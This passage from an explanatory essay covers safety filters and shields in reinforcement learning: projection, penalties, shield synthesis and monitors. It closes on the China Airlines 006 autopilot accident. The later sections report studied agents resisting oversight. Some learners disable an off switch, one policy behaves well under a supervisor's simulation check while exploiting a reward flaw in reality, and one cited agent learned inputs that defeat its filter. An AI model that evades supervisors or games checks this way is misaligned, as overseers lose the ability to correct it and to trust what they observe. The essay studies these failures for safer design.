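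Hand-written controllers can have the same trouble. Tabbara and colleagues reviewed their failed block-stacking runs and found that the filter had usually moved the gripper to a position where it could no longer grasp the block. The controller followed a fixed plan and had no routine for recovering.

Some learned policies still work well with a filter. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand had to turn objects to 1,200 target positions. A learned filter cut the number of drops from 16 to 4, while success at a coarse tolerance fell only from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. Success at precise positioning fell more, from 75.6 to 67.2 percent. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports that a learned filter let a strong imitation policy work without unnecessary overrides.

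## Training a policy behind a filter

In Wu and colleagues' games, a filter kept overriding policies that had trained without one. An obvious remedy is to leave the filter on during training, so that the policy learns with its corrections in place. There is also a more practical reason to do this: the filter stops the dangerous actions a policy will try when it learns by trial and error on a real machine. But projection keeps the policy from learning how wrong its proposals were, as Cao and colleagues observed.

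### Different mistakes, same reward

Suppose a policy chooses a single number and the highest permitted value is 1. Whether the policy proposes 1.2 or 5, the machine executes 1 and the reward is the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

The harm depends on where the best action lies. Suppose the filter replaces any proposal above 1 with 1, and the reward is minus the squared distance of the executed action from 0.5. Every proposal above 1 then earns −0.25. A learner that follows the slope of the reward will move from 0.9 down towards 0.5, because the slope at 0.9 is −0.8, but it will stay at 1.2 or 5, where the slope is zero. If the reward instead grows with the executed action, the best permitted action is 1, and every proposal of 1 or more produces it. The executed action is then as good as the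 filter allows, but nothing stops the proposals from drifting to 5 or 50.

Many learners draw their proposals from a bell curve and adjust its centre. This randomness helps when the centre is near the limit. If the best action is 0.5, the centre is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, about a quarter of the proposals fall below 1. Nearly all of these earn more than −0.25, so the learner moves the centre down. If the centre is 5, practically no proposal falls below 1, and the learner gets almost no information about which way to move it.

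The same thing happens in ordinary training without a safety filter, because proposals drawn from a bell curve can exceed a motor's limits. The usual software clips these proposals to the limit, but the learner still calculates its update from the original proposal. A good result moves the curve's centre towards the proposal with a strength equal to the distance between them divided by the variance. With a centre of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, proposals of 1.2 and 1.7 are both clipped to 1, but they move the centre with strengths of 4.4 and 10. In 2018, Fujita and Maeda proposed using the average strength for all proposals clipped to the same limit, which is about 4.2 here. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, but training still doesn't discourage proposals beyond the limit.

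### The filter as part of the world or part of the policy

Many learners use two networks, the policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The learner changes the policy to raise the critic's estimate. Markgraf and colleagues compare two places to put the filter in this arrangement.

When the filter is part of the world, the learner treats it like gravity or friction. The critic rates proposed actions and has to pick up the filter's effect from experience. When the filter is part of the policy, it forms the last step of the policy's calculation and the critic rates executed actions. The learner must then work out how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For a policy without randomness, the two updates are:

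filter in the world: update = *G* × (slope of the critic at the proposed action)

filter in the policy: update = *G* × *J* × (slope of the critic at the executed action)

Here *G* is the effect of the policy's parameters on its proposal, and *J* is a matrix that gives the effect of each component of the proposal on each component of the executed action.

Suppose an action has two components and the first may not exceed 1. The policy proposes (3, 0.2) and the machine executes (1, 0.2). The reward is minus the squared distance from the best action, (0.4, 0.8). At the executed action the reward's slope is (−1.2, 1.2), so the first component should fall and the second should rise. But lowering the first component of the proposal from 3 to 2.9 would not change the executed action, so *J* turns the slope into (0, 1.2). The learner raises the second component to 0.8, and from then on it proposes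 (3, 0.8) and the machine executes (1, 0.8).

In general, the update loses its component at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction the policy would have to move to get back inside. At a corner, the update can disappear entirely. For example, if both components of the action are limited to 1 and the policy proposes (3, 2), the filtered action is (1, 1). Small changes to the proposal don't change that result, so the update is zero.

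In principle, putting the filter in the world does not avoid this. A perfect critic would give (3, 0.2) and (2.9, 0.2) the same value, so its slope would also be (0, 1.2). But a real critic is a network fitted to limited data, so its estimate may keep some slope beyond the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this inaccuracy can help the policy. With the filter in the policy, *J* removes the missing component however accurate the critic is.

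They illustrated both problems with one state of a small simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic, then adjusted a proposal for 50 steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the world, it settled outside the permitted set, at a point whose projection was not the best action. With the filter in the policy, it also failed to reach the best action.

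Markgraf and colleagues also proved that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, so any difference comes from learning. One family of algorithms draws proposals at random and uses a critic that rates situations instead of actions. With these algorithms, both arrangements make identical updates if they have the same starting networks and the same experience.

### Results on four simulated tasks

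Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a robot that must get past obstacles to reach a goal, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They used two algorithms, TD3, which produces a deterministic policy, and A2C, which produces a stochastic one. They trained each version seven times and tested each trained policy from ten random starting points.

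With A2C the two arrangements scored the same, as the proof requires. With TD3, putting the filter in the policy gave a slightly better score on the pendulum but clearly worse scores on the other three tasks, where some training runs never settled on a good policy.

The remedies all make large corrections costly. When the filter is in the world, the usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

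penalty = *w* × ‖proposed − executed‖²

The designer chooses the weight *w*. On the number line, with *w* at 0.5, a proposal of 1.2 receives a penalty of 0.02 and a proposal of 5 receives a penalty of 8, so the learner can now distinguish them. The standard fix for integrator windup also uses the difference between the proposed and permitted values.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore what *J* removes. Earlier researchers therefore added the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. This moves proposals towards the boundary, but its effect weakens as they get closer, and it doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the proposed action onwards. This critic can steer the policy away from situations where the filter would have to intervene.

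The table gives the average TD3 scores, where closer to zero is better. Each remedy is shown at the best of four weights.

| Task | World, no remedy | World, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
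| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies helped on every task when the filter was in the policy. The penalty critic did better where good actions tend to lie well inside the permitted set, and the extra loss did better among obstacles, where the shortest safe path runs along the edge. Choosing the best of four weights makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, and scores varied widely from run to run. Putting the filter in the policy also made training about 4 to 12 times slower, because the learner must calculate *J* at each update. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the plain filter in the world a strong default, especially where a good weight is hard to find.

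### How a penalty can mislead

The penalty weight *w* is hard to choose because a small penalty can leave most of the overrides in place, while a large one can make the policy more cautious than the safety rule requires. Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its executed speed, the speed limit is 1, and its proposals vary around a centre with a standard deviation of 0.3. With *w* at 1, the best centre is about 1.11, the filter overrides 64 percent of proposals, and the average executed speed is 0.93. With *w* at 10, the best centre is about 0.77, the filter overrides 22 percent, and the average executed speed falls to 0.73. A policy without the random variation would propose exactly 1 in both cases.

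In the building task, a larger penalty eliminated the overrides but made the building's management worse. With TD3 and the filter as part of the environment, overrides per simulated day fell from 17.2 without a penalty to 3.1 at the smallest weight and zero at the two largest, but the score was worse at every weight than without a penalty. On the pendulum, TD3 had only 0.01 overrides per episode without a penalty, yet the largest penalty lowered its score from −11.5 to −45.5.

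A penalty can even increase the number of overrides. A2C without a penalty scored −19.5 on the obstacle task, with 57 overrides per episode. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1, overrides rose to 66, 97 and 100, apparently every step of the episode, and the score fell to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance, and to A2C's already strong result without a penalty. The formula may also contribute, because it penalizes the size of corrections and not their number. One correction of 1 adds the same penalty as a hundred corrections of 0.1. They do not report the sizes, so it isn't clear whether corrections became smaller as they became more frequent.

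Good evidence still supports penalties. A penalty weight of 0.5 cut A2C's overrides on the pendulum from 170 per episode to fewer than one and improved its score from −177 to −25. Markgraf and colleagues also cite Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025), who found in flight tests on real quadrotors that penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none.

### Replacement and masking as alternatives to projection

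Projection stays unusually close to a forbidden proposal because it executes the nearest permitted action. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with masking and with *replacement*, which here means executing a random permitted action. They used a pendulum and a quadrotor, five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered learners still had some after their scores levelled off.

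On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. The number line example suggests why. Suppose the permitted actions run from −1 to 1 and the reward equals the executed action. Under projection, a proposal of 5 earns 1, the highest possible reward. Under random replacement, it earns 0 on average, so the policy does better by proposing 1 itself. Replacement still treats 1.2 and 5 alike, but both now earn less on average than a good permitted proposal.

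Krasowski and colleagues note that projection sends every forbidden proposal to the boundary of the permitted set, so the learner tries boundary actions too often and interior actions too rarely. Random replacement spreads its trials over the whole set. But this randomness may hurt a policy that already has a good plan, and on a real machine a random action can be permitted but still undesirable.

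Their version of masking for continuous actions removes aliasing by shrinking the full range of proposals to fit the permitted range, so each proposal has its own result. If proposals run from −5 to 5 and permitted actions from −1 to 1, the machine executes 5 as 1 and 1.2 as 0.24. However, the same proposal now produces different actions in different situations, and both ranges must be boxes with the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions. Masking earned less reward than replacement on average.

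Krasowski and colleagues also compared training the learner on its original proposal, on the executed action, and on its proposal with a penalty for needing a correction. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and did better than the average unfiltered learner. Training on the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, where the executed action is unrelated to the proposal. These tests covered only two stabilisation tasks, in which staying safe and doing well mostly require the same behaviour.

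### Blending instead of switching

Cao and colleagues avoid a sudden switch between the policy and a fallback. Their method executes a mixture of the two:

executed = (1 − λ) × proposed + λ × fallback

The fallback's mixing weight λ is near 0 when the machine is well within its safe region and rises to 1 at the edge. If the fallback is 0 and λ is 0.9, proposals of 1.2 and 5 become 0.12 and 0.5. The results differ, so the learner can still learn which way to adjust its proposals. Aliasing returns only when λ reaches 1 and the fallback fully replaces the proposal.

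They compared blending with a hard switch on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback always steers to position zero, and the policy had to reach a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With the hard switch and the two more distant targets, the share of interventions fell until about 20,000 steps, then stopped falling just as the critic's errors rose sharply. With blending, the policy relied on the fallback less and less.

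On a harder quadrotor task, blending scored 741 with no violations, while a barrier filter scored 132 and the hard switch scored 18, both with violations. On a blood glucose control task, the hard switch scored slightly better than blending, at −124 against −131, and neither had violations. Blending needs a trustworthy fallback action in every situation, not only at the edge of the safe region, and many machines don't have one.

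### Training on the task reward alone

Some work from 2026 rejects penalties and has the policy learn which overrides matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that when safety and the task favour different actions, combining them in one objective produces conflicting updates. They train the policy and the filter together but give the policy only the task reward. An override that slows the robot reduces this reward, which pushes the policy towards proposing a different action.

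Their ablation shows how much this adaptation can help. On a simulated driving task, the policy trained through the filter scored 19.2 and was safe in every run. When it trained without experiencing the filter's effects, it scored 9.0 and was safe in 98.4 percent of runs. A policy trained from the start through a finished filter scored 18.5 and was always safe, so most of the benefit came from training through a filter, whether or not the filter was still changing.

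Wu and colleagues reached a similar result in their contest between four-legged robots. They trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then kept that filter on while the policy learned to win. In the version where both robots try to cross each other's line, the policy won 76.5 percent of its games and was safe in 90 percent. Adding the same filter afterwards to four policies trained without it raised the share of games in which they were safe by as much as 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. None of the four won more than 53.5 percent of its games.

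Wu and colleagues also saw feints and sudden turns appear earlier in training. They suggest that the filter saved the policy from having to learn the safety rules by falling over. On this view, it is sensible for the policy to rely on the filter for safety and specialise in the task.

These results show strong performance, but they don't establish that the policies learned to avoid overrides in general. The task reward discourages an override only if the override lowers that reward. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a moving point has to stay between −1 and 1, although the reward is greatest at −2 and 2. The trained policy scored −220.6, close to the −219.4 of a controller calculated by hand. But a policy that always accelerated outwards and left all the braking to a perfect filter would also score about as well as possible. Wu and colleagues write that their policy learns to avoid unnecessary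 overrides, and its win rate makes this plausible. Neither group reports override rates, which would have tested the idea directly.

### What happens without the filter

Dependence on a filter can cause harm only when the filter is missing or not working, such as when a sensor fails, someone switches the filter off for maintenance, or engineers copy the policy to another machine without it. A policy that learned to propose 5 under a limit of 1 will then execute 5. It never executed 5 during training, so its critic has no data on the consequences and may still rate 5 as highly as 1.

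Markgraf, Zhang and Wu and their colleagues all tested their trained policies with the filter on, so they didn't measure this danger directly. The override counts give indirect evidence, because switching the filter off would not have changed a test in which it never overrode the policy. With the filter in the world and no penalty, TD3 came close to this on the pendulum, with 0.01 overrides per episode, while A2C had 170 on the same task with the same filter. Training behind a filter therefore doesn't always produce dependence, and the learning algorithm makes a large difference.

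If the filter overrides any actions, the number of overrides does not show how bad an unfiltered run would be. Suppose a car makes 1,000 decisions on a journey and the filter changes only one, to brake before a wall. The override rate is 0.1 percent, but without the filter the car crashes. Another policy might propose 1.001 at every step under a limit of 1. Its override rate is 100 percent, but removing the filter would hardly change its movements. After the first override that significantly changes the outcome, the unfiltered machine also reaches situations that the filtered test never included. Only a test with the filter off, in simulation or somewhere a failure is harmless, can show what the policy does in those situations.

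### What zero violations and the override rate tell an overseer

A record of zero violations is evidence about the filter, because a sound filter gives a policy that proposes random actions the same perfect record as one that has learned to drive safely. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, policies with the same safety guarantee needed very different amounts of correction. With TD3 and the filter treated as part of the environment, the filter intervened 194 times per episode without a penalty and 46 times with the largest penalty.

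The override rate shows that difference, but it needs to be read alongside the average correction size and the task score. The average correction size distinguishes proposals of 1.2 from proposals of 5, and the task score helps identify a policy that avoids overrides by doing very little. In the building task, the policies with no overrides managed the building worse than the policy with 17 a day.

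The override rate also depends on the filter. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter and a policy in turns. At first the filter forbids every action whose consequences its model of the robot can't predict with confidence. As the robot collects data, the model improves and the filter permits more. In their tests, this method led to less than a hundredth as many failures during training as the methods they compared it with. But as such a filter permits more, the override rate could fall even if the policy kept proposing the same actions. To find out whether a policy has improved, an overseer would have to run its old and new versions behind the same filter.

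## Shields, and learners whose actions are changed

Most of the filters described so far correct numbers, such as speeds and steering angles. When a policy chooses from a list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, there may be no obvious nearest permitted action. Computer security researchers faced this problem with untrusted programs before shields were used in reinforcement learning. Their definitions of a correct monitor don't specify which action should replace a forbidden one or who is told about the replacement.

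### Monitors that edit a program's actions

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors that stop a program when it is about to break a rule. One example rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and stop it if it then tries to send a message. In a footnote, Schneider calls replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one "not materially different" from stopping the program.

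Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also drop single actions and insert new ones. They set two requirements. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule. *Transparency*, used here in a different sense from openness, means that the monitor has no noticeable effect on a program that already obeys the rule.

Their results support Schneider's footnote only in part. If a program may try actions in any order, and the monitor must let each permitted action through before it checks the next, then a monitor that can drop and insert actions can enforce exactly the same rules as one that can only stop the program. But if the monitor may delay actions, it can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a finite run. It holds all the actions back until the whole sequence obeys the rule, then releases them.

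Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where a program that takes apples must pay for the same number, either before or after taking them. If the program takes apples and then does something other than pay, the monitor drops the take action and issues a warning.

Neither soundness nor transparency requires that warning. In their model, outsiders can see only the monitor's output, not what the program tried to do, so a monitor that dropped the action silently would be just as sound and transparent. The two requirements also don't specify what should replace a forbidden sequence, because any permitted output is sound and transparency applies only to programs that obey the rule.

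*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) showed that two monitors for the same rule can respond very differently to a violation. It compared the market monitor that Ligatti and colleagues had drawn with one built by following the construction in their proof. When a program obeys the rule, the monitors' outputs differ at most in the order of taking and paying, which the rule treats as equivalent. When a program takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two, the drawn monitor issues a warning and lets the program take and pay for the two apples. The monitor built from the proof outputs nothing, because no later action can make up for the unpaid apple.

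Later researchers proposed also requiring that a small fault in the input cause only a small change in the output. A designer can also rank the possible interventions to determine which one is chosen. In *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026), a monitor for robots that work beside people rates the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency. It then picks the mildest permitted response, which may be to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. Computer-checked proofs guarantee that it never picks a harsher response than the rule requires. The monitor also outputs the risk level, so whoever receives the action can see the reason for it.

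### Building a shield as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to learning systems. One of its examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after it opens or closes.

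The designer supplies the rule and a rough model of the tank that gives only the range of possible flows. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the shield chooses the valve's position and an imaginary opponent chooses any flows the model allows. The shield may permit an action only if it can still keep the rule forever afterward, whatever the opponent does.

The algorithm finds these actions by working backwards from failure. Suppose the level is in whole litres and 100 counts as an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is a losing position, because the opponent can add 2. With two seconds left, 96 is losing because it can become 98 with one second left. With three seconds left, 94 is losing. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again,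 so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres.

A filter that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open when the tank held 97 litres. A second later the tank would hold 99 litres, and every available action might be forbidden.

The full game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. The game leaves out the learner's task, which is to keep the water hot with as little energy as possible, so the same shield works with any learner.

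Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some world that fits the model and everything observed so far. This limits how often the shield steps in, but not which permitted action it substitutes. Under their definition, that choice is "arbitrary but fixed". A valve has only one other position, but a robot that proposes going north could be sent south as readily as east.

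### Before the policy or after it

A shield placed before the policy limits it to a list of permitted actions, as in masking. The system then always executes the action the policy chose, so the override rate is zero no matter how much the shield restricts the policy. An overseer would need to know how many actions the shield removed and whether the policy would otherwise have chosen one of them.

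A shield placed after the policy replaces forbidden proposals. It also works with a policy that has finished training, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that such a policy needs no information about the shield. To make the substitutes less arbitrary, they let the learner submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked permitted action and chooses a different one only if every action on the list is forbidden. This is a practical answer to the problem of distance between listed actions, because the policy's ranking determines which substitute is closest.

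Their argument that ordinary learning methods still work behind a shield requires the shield to choose substitutes in the same way throughout training, and generally requires the learner to see the shield's internal state. In the tank, that state includes how long the valve has been in its present position. At 50 litres, the shield lets the learner close the valve if it has been open for three seconds, but otherwise keeps it open. A learner that sees only the water level would get different results from the same proposal and could not tell why.

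### Crediting an action the learner did not choose

Suppose a robot proposes going north into a wall, the shield sends it east instead, and the robot earns a reward of 5. The learner credits east with the 5. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for what it records for north. It can record a punishment, such as −1, which teaches it that north was a bad proposal without letting the robot hit the wall. Or it can credit north with the same 5, but then it has no reason to stop proposing north, because the shield always substitutes a safe action.

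The shield has to stay on after training under both options. Punishment discourages forbidden proposals but doesn't guarantee that the finished policy makes none. With a ranked list, the learner gets more information from each step because it can update its estimate for every forbidden action on the list as well as for the one executed.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded learner that used punishments and a list of three actions reached the highest reward, while an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the learner with a shield, a list of three actions and no punishments found the best path. Versions with punishments, or with only one action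 on the list, settled on a worse path.

In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score was about the same as without the shield. In the water tank, all the learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

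These results are good evidence that a shield doesn't have to slow learning, at least on small tasks. They don't settle whether to penalize a learner for proposals the shield corrects. Penalties made things worse in the larger grid, but Krasowski and colleagues found that they helped with a pendulum and a quadrotor. The shields in the grid tests had exact models of their environments, so those tests could not show what happens when the model is wrong.

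### When the model is wrong or the view is partial

Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of at most 2. The shield permits opening it when the tank holds 93 litres, and if nothing flows out, the tank overflows within three seconds.

The shield may detect the fault, because its model rules out a rise of 3 litres in one second. Alshiekh and colleagues build the game so that such an event counts as a win for the shield, since the shield has to succeed only in worlds that fit the model. In their simplified tank game, the shield stays in this winning state from then on, so it permits every action. They point out that reaching this state proves the model wrong. An engineer could add an alarm for this state, but the construction doesn't include one.

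A faulty sensor can be harder to notice. If the gauge always reads 3 litres too low, it shows 93 when the tank holds 96, and opening the valve can again make the tank overflow. The gauge still shows the right changes from one second to the next, so its readings fit the model until the water spills. A designer who knows the gauge may be wrong by up to 3 litres can forbid opening the valve above a reading of 90. This restores the guarantee but also rules out some safe openings.

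The guarantee therefore holds only if the model covers every relevant disturbance and measurement error, which Krasowski and colleagues state as a condition for any provably safe method. They add that designers often weaken the rule so that a collision others make unavoidable does not count against the system. Proofs about a monitor's decisions don't remove this dependence on the model. Rashid's proofs start from the sensor readings, and whoever installs the system is responsible for the sensors and the choice of safety thresholds. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor can also fail because the program bypasses it and reaches a device directly.

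### Limits on how long a shield may deviate

A shield that replaces one action and then returns control to the system is preferable to one that takes over permanently. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) therefore introduced shields that, under certain assumptions, may differ from the original system for at most *k* steps in a row. The designer can build a shield with some finite limit, measure that limit, and then try smaller values of *k* until no such shield exists.

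For some rules, there is no finite limit on how long a shield may have to overrule a program after a single mistake. Suppose a machine must choose one of two lamps at the start and keep only that one lit. If the program lights both, the shield has to switch one off, say lamp B. The program may then continue with lamp B alone, which would have been permitted at the start, and the shield would have to overrule it forever.

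The tank's shield can't guarantee a limit on how long it overrides the policy either. If the level is down to 1 litre and the inflow only just matches the outflow, the shield has to hold the valve open for as long as this lasts, even if the policy proposes closing it each second.

A designer can also minimise total deviation. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) describes shields that choose each substitute to give the smallest expected deviation over a set number of future steps. Suppose the program with the lamps continues with lamp B in 80 percent of runs. Over the ten steps after the first correction, a shield would deviate eight times on average if it chose A and twice if it chose B. The two choices would be equal under a rule that compared only the present step.

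### A decision model in which executed actions can differ

All these constructions concern the shield. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked what the learner does in response. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the present state and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next. It assumes that the machine executes whatever the policy chooses. They added a function that gives the probability of each executed action:

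*P*(*a* | π, *s*)

Here *a* is the executed action, *s* is the state and π is the whole policy. Under projection, the function moves all the probability of a forbidden proposal to the nearest permitted action. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before deciding what it may do in reality. Langlois and Everitt call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

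Many learning algorithms keep a score for each action in each state, and raise or lower it towards a target:

target for score(*s*, *a*) = reward + γ × score(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *a* is the action the machine executed, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The algorithms differ in which next action, *a*′, they use.

To estimate future reward, *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest score, while *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action that the policy proposes next. Both algorithms receive the action the machine executed, but their estimates assume that it will execute the actions they choose in future. Langlois and Everitt proved that both end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed an action.

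*Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the machine executes next, so it accounts for future substitutions but not for any change to the current action. It may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the system replaces an action only when the policy picks it with certainty, and no policy satisfies the algorithm's equations in that case.

*Evolution strategies* do not keep such scores. They try many versions of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward, so they take full account of substitutions. The policies they find can avoid substitutions in two ways. A policy may move to states where the overseer has less control, for example by disabling an off switch. It may also change its proposals, or how it appears to a supervisor, so that the supervisor lets it proceed.

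### Which learners resisted

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in three small environments. In the one they designed, the policy first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task properly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the policy reaches reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its action with an abort, which earns −3.

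The other two environments are grids adapted from work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the robot on its way to a goal unless the robot first disables its off switch. In the other, the robot can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random and it has trouble reaching the goal.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables switch | Drinks whisky |
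|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The average rewards follow from the rules of the first task. The choices in that task were the same in all 100 training runs. The grid results come from 15 runs and were less steady. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch towards the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to instability caused by a fixed learning rate.

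In the first task, when the supervisor replaces a Q-learner's action with an abort, the learner records the −3 against aborting, not against the action it chose. Its score for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3, so it tries the exploit again. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality leads to an abort, so it chooses simulation. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's check but exploits the flaw in reality. A policy that chose reality and completed the task properly everywhere would average 1.8.

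Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learner may be the best of the four for an overseer, because its blocked attempts reveal the flaw in the reward. The supervisor overrides this learner in nine episodes out of ten. It never overrides the evolution strategy's policy, and would never override the honest one either, so an overseer can't tell from the override rate which of the two is exploiting the flaw.

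### Why hiding a substitution can encourage resistance

No algorithm both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions has no incentive to disable the switch, but it also doesn't learn that whisky will disrupt its later moves. Ignoring substitutions can hurt performance on ordinary machines too. If a safety system slows a delivery robot whenever people are near, a learner that ignores this will keep planning routes through crowded corridors as if the robot could travel at full speed.

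The result also depends on whether the learner updates the score of the action it proposed or the one that was executed. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it updated the score of its proposed action, because the random moves would then be part of how the world responds to a proposal. By the same reasoning, a Q-learner whose interruptions were hidden from it would learn that moving forward sometimes fails, and that this stops after it has disabled the switch. Hiding the substitution would therefore give this learner a reason to resist, whereas telling it which action was executed would not.

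This gives designers some control. They could have a learner credit its proposed action when a motor reaches its speed limit, so that it learns to plan around the limit, and credit the executed action when a person interrupts it. Langlois and Everitt note that a change can count as part of the world only if it depends on the policy's choice in the present state. A supervisor who tests the policy in other states doesn't meet that condition.

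Many of the training methods in the previous section penalise overrides, but this doesn't separate useful adaptation from resistance. The penalty favours a car that reduces the danger by slowing down early, so that its filter doesn't have to brake, but it also favours a robot that weakens its supervisor by disabling its off switch. The penalty is safer when the learner can't affect the filter or what the filter observes.

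The proofs about Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also assume that the machine executes every action in every state again and again during training, but a permanent shield prevents it from ever executing a forbidden action. If the learner updates only the scores of executed actions, a forbidden action's score stays at its starting value. If that value is 0 and the best permitted action is worth −1, the learner will propose the forbidden action forever without ever observing its result. Punishing the proposal, as Alshiekh and colleagues suggest, would correct this, but the learner would then no longer be ignoring the shield.

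Krasowski and colleagues tested penalties on a pendulum and a quadrotor, which had no off switch to disable or supervisor to mislead, so their results cover only part of this trade-off. There is some evidence of resistance outside such small grids. In a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Langlois and Everitt, a learned filter blocked an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

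## China Airlines 006: an autopilot that hid a failing engine's effects

An automatic controller can hide a problem without changing anyone's command, by correcting the problem's effects until it can correct no further. On 19 February 1985, an autopilot that did this contributed to a Boeing 747SP rolling over and falling more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. All 274 people on board survived.

China Airlines Flight 006 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot when one of its outer engines lost thrust. The autopilot kept the wings almost level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. It was offsetting a disturbance, as cruise control does on a hill. This was not projection, because nobody had proposed a forbidden action and the autopilot replaced no command, so an override rate would have been zero throughout. But as with silent substitution, nobody reported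 the correction until there was no margin left for further correction.

### How the autopilot reached its limit

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from the data recorder in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet in light turbulence. One automatic system held the altitude and adjusted the throttles to keep a steady speed. The autopilot kept the wings level with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft. It did not use the rudder, the tail surface that swings the nose left or right.

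At about 10:11:10 Pacific time, the throttles moved forward to recover some speed. Three engines responded, but engine 4, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power. The NTSB attributes this to wear in its fuel control and to the extra load of supplying most of the air for the air conditioning. In the NTSB's analysis, the engine flamed out at about 10:12:42, but one of its formal findings, reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, is that the engine only "hung" at low power. Either way, the left wing had more thrust than the right, which pulled the aircraft round to the right and tended to roll it that way.

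The table shows how the autopilot responded. The airspeeds at 10:13:43 and 10:13:58 are estimates from the readings on either side.

| Time | Airspeed (knots) | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | 255 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 250 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 243 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 236 | 22.9° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 233 | 22.9° left | Level |
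| 10:14:33 | 225 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 221 | 20° left | 64° right |

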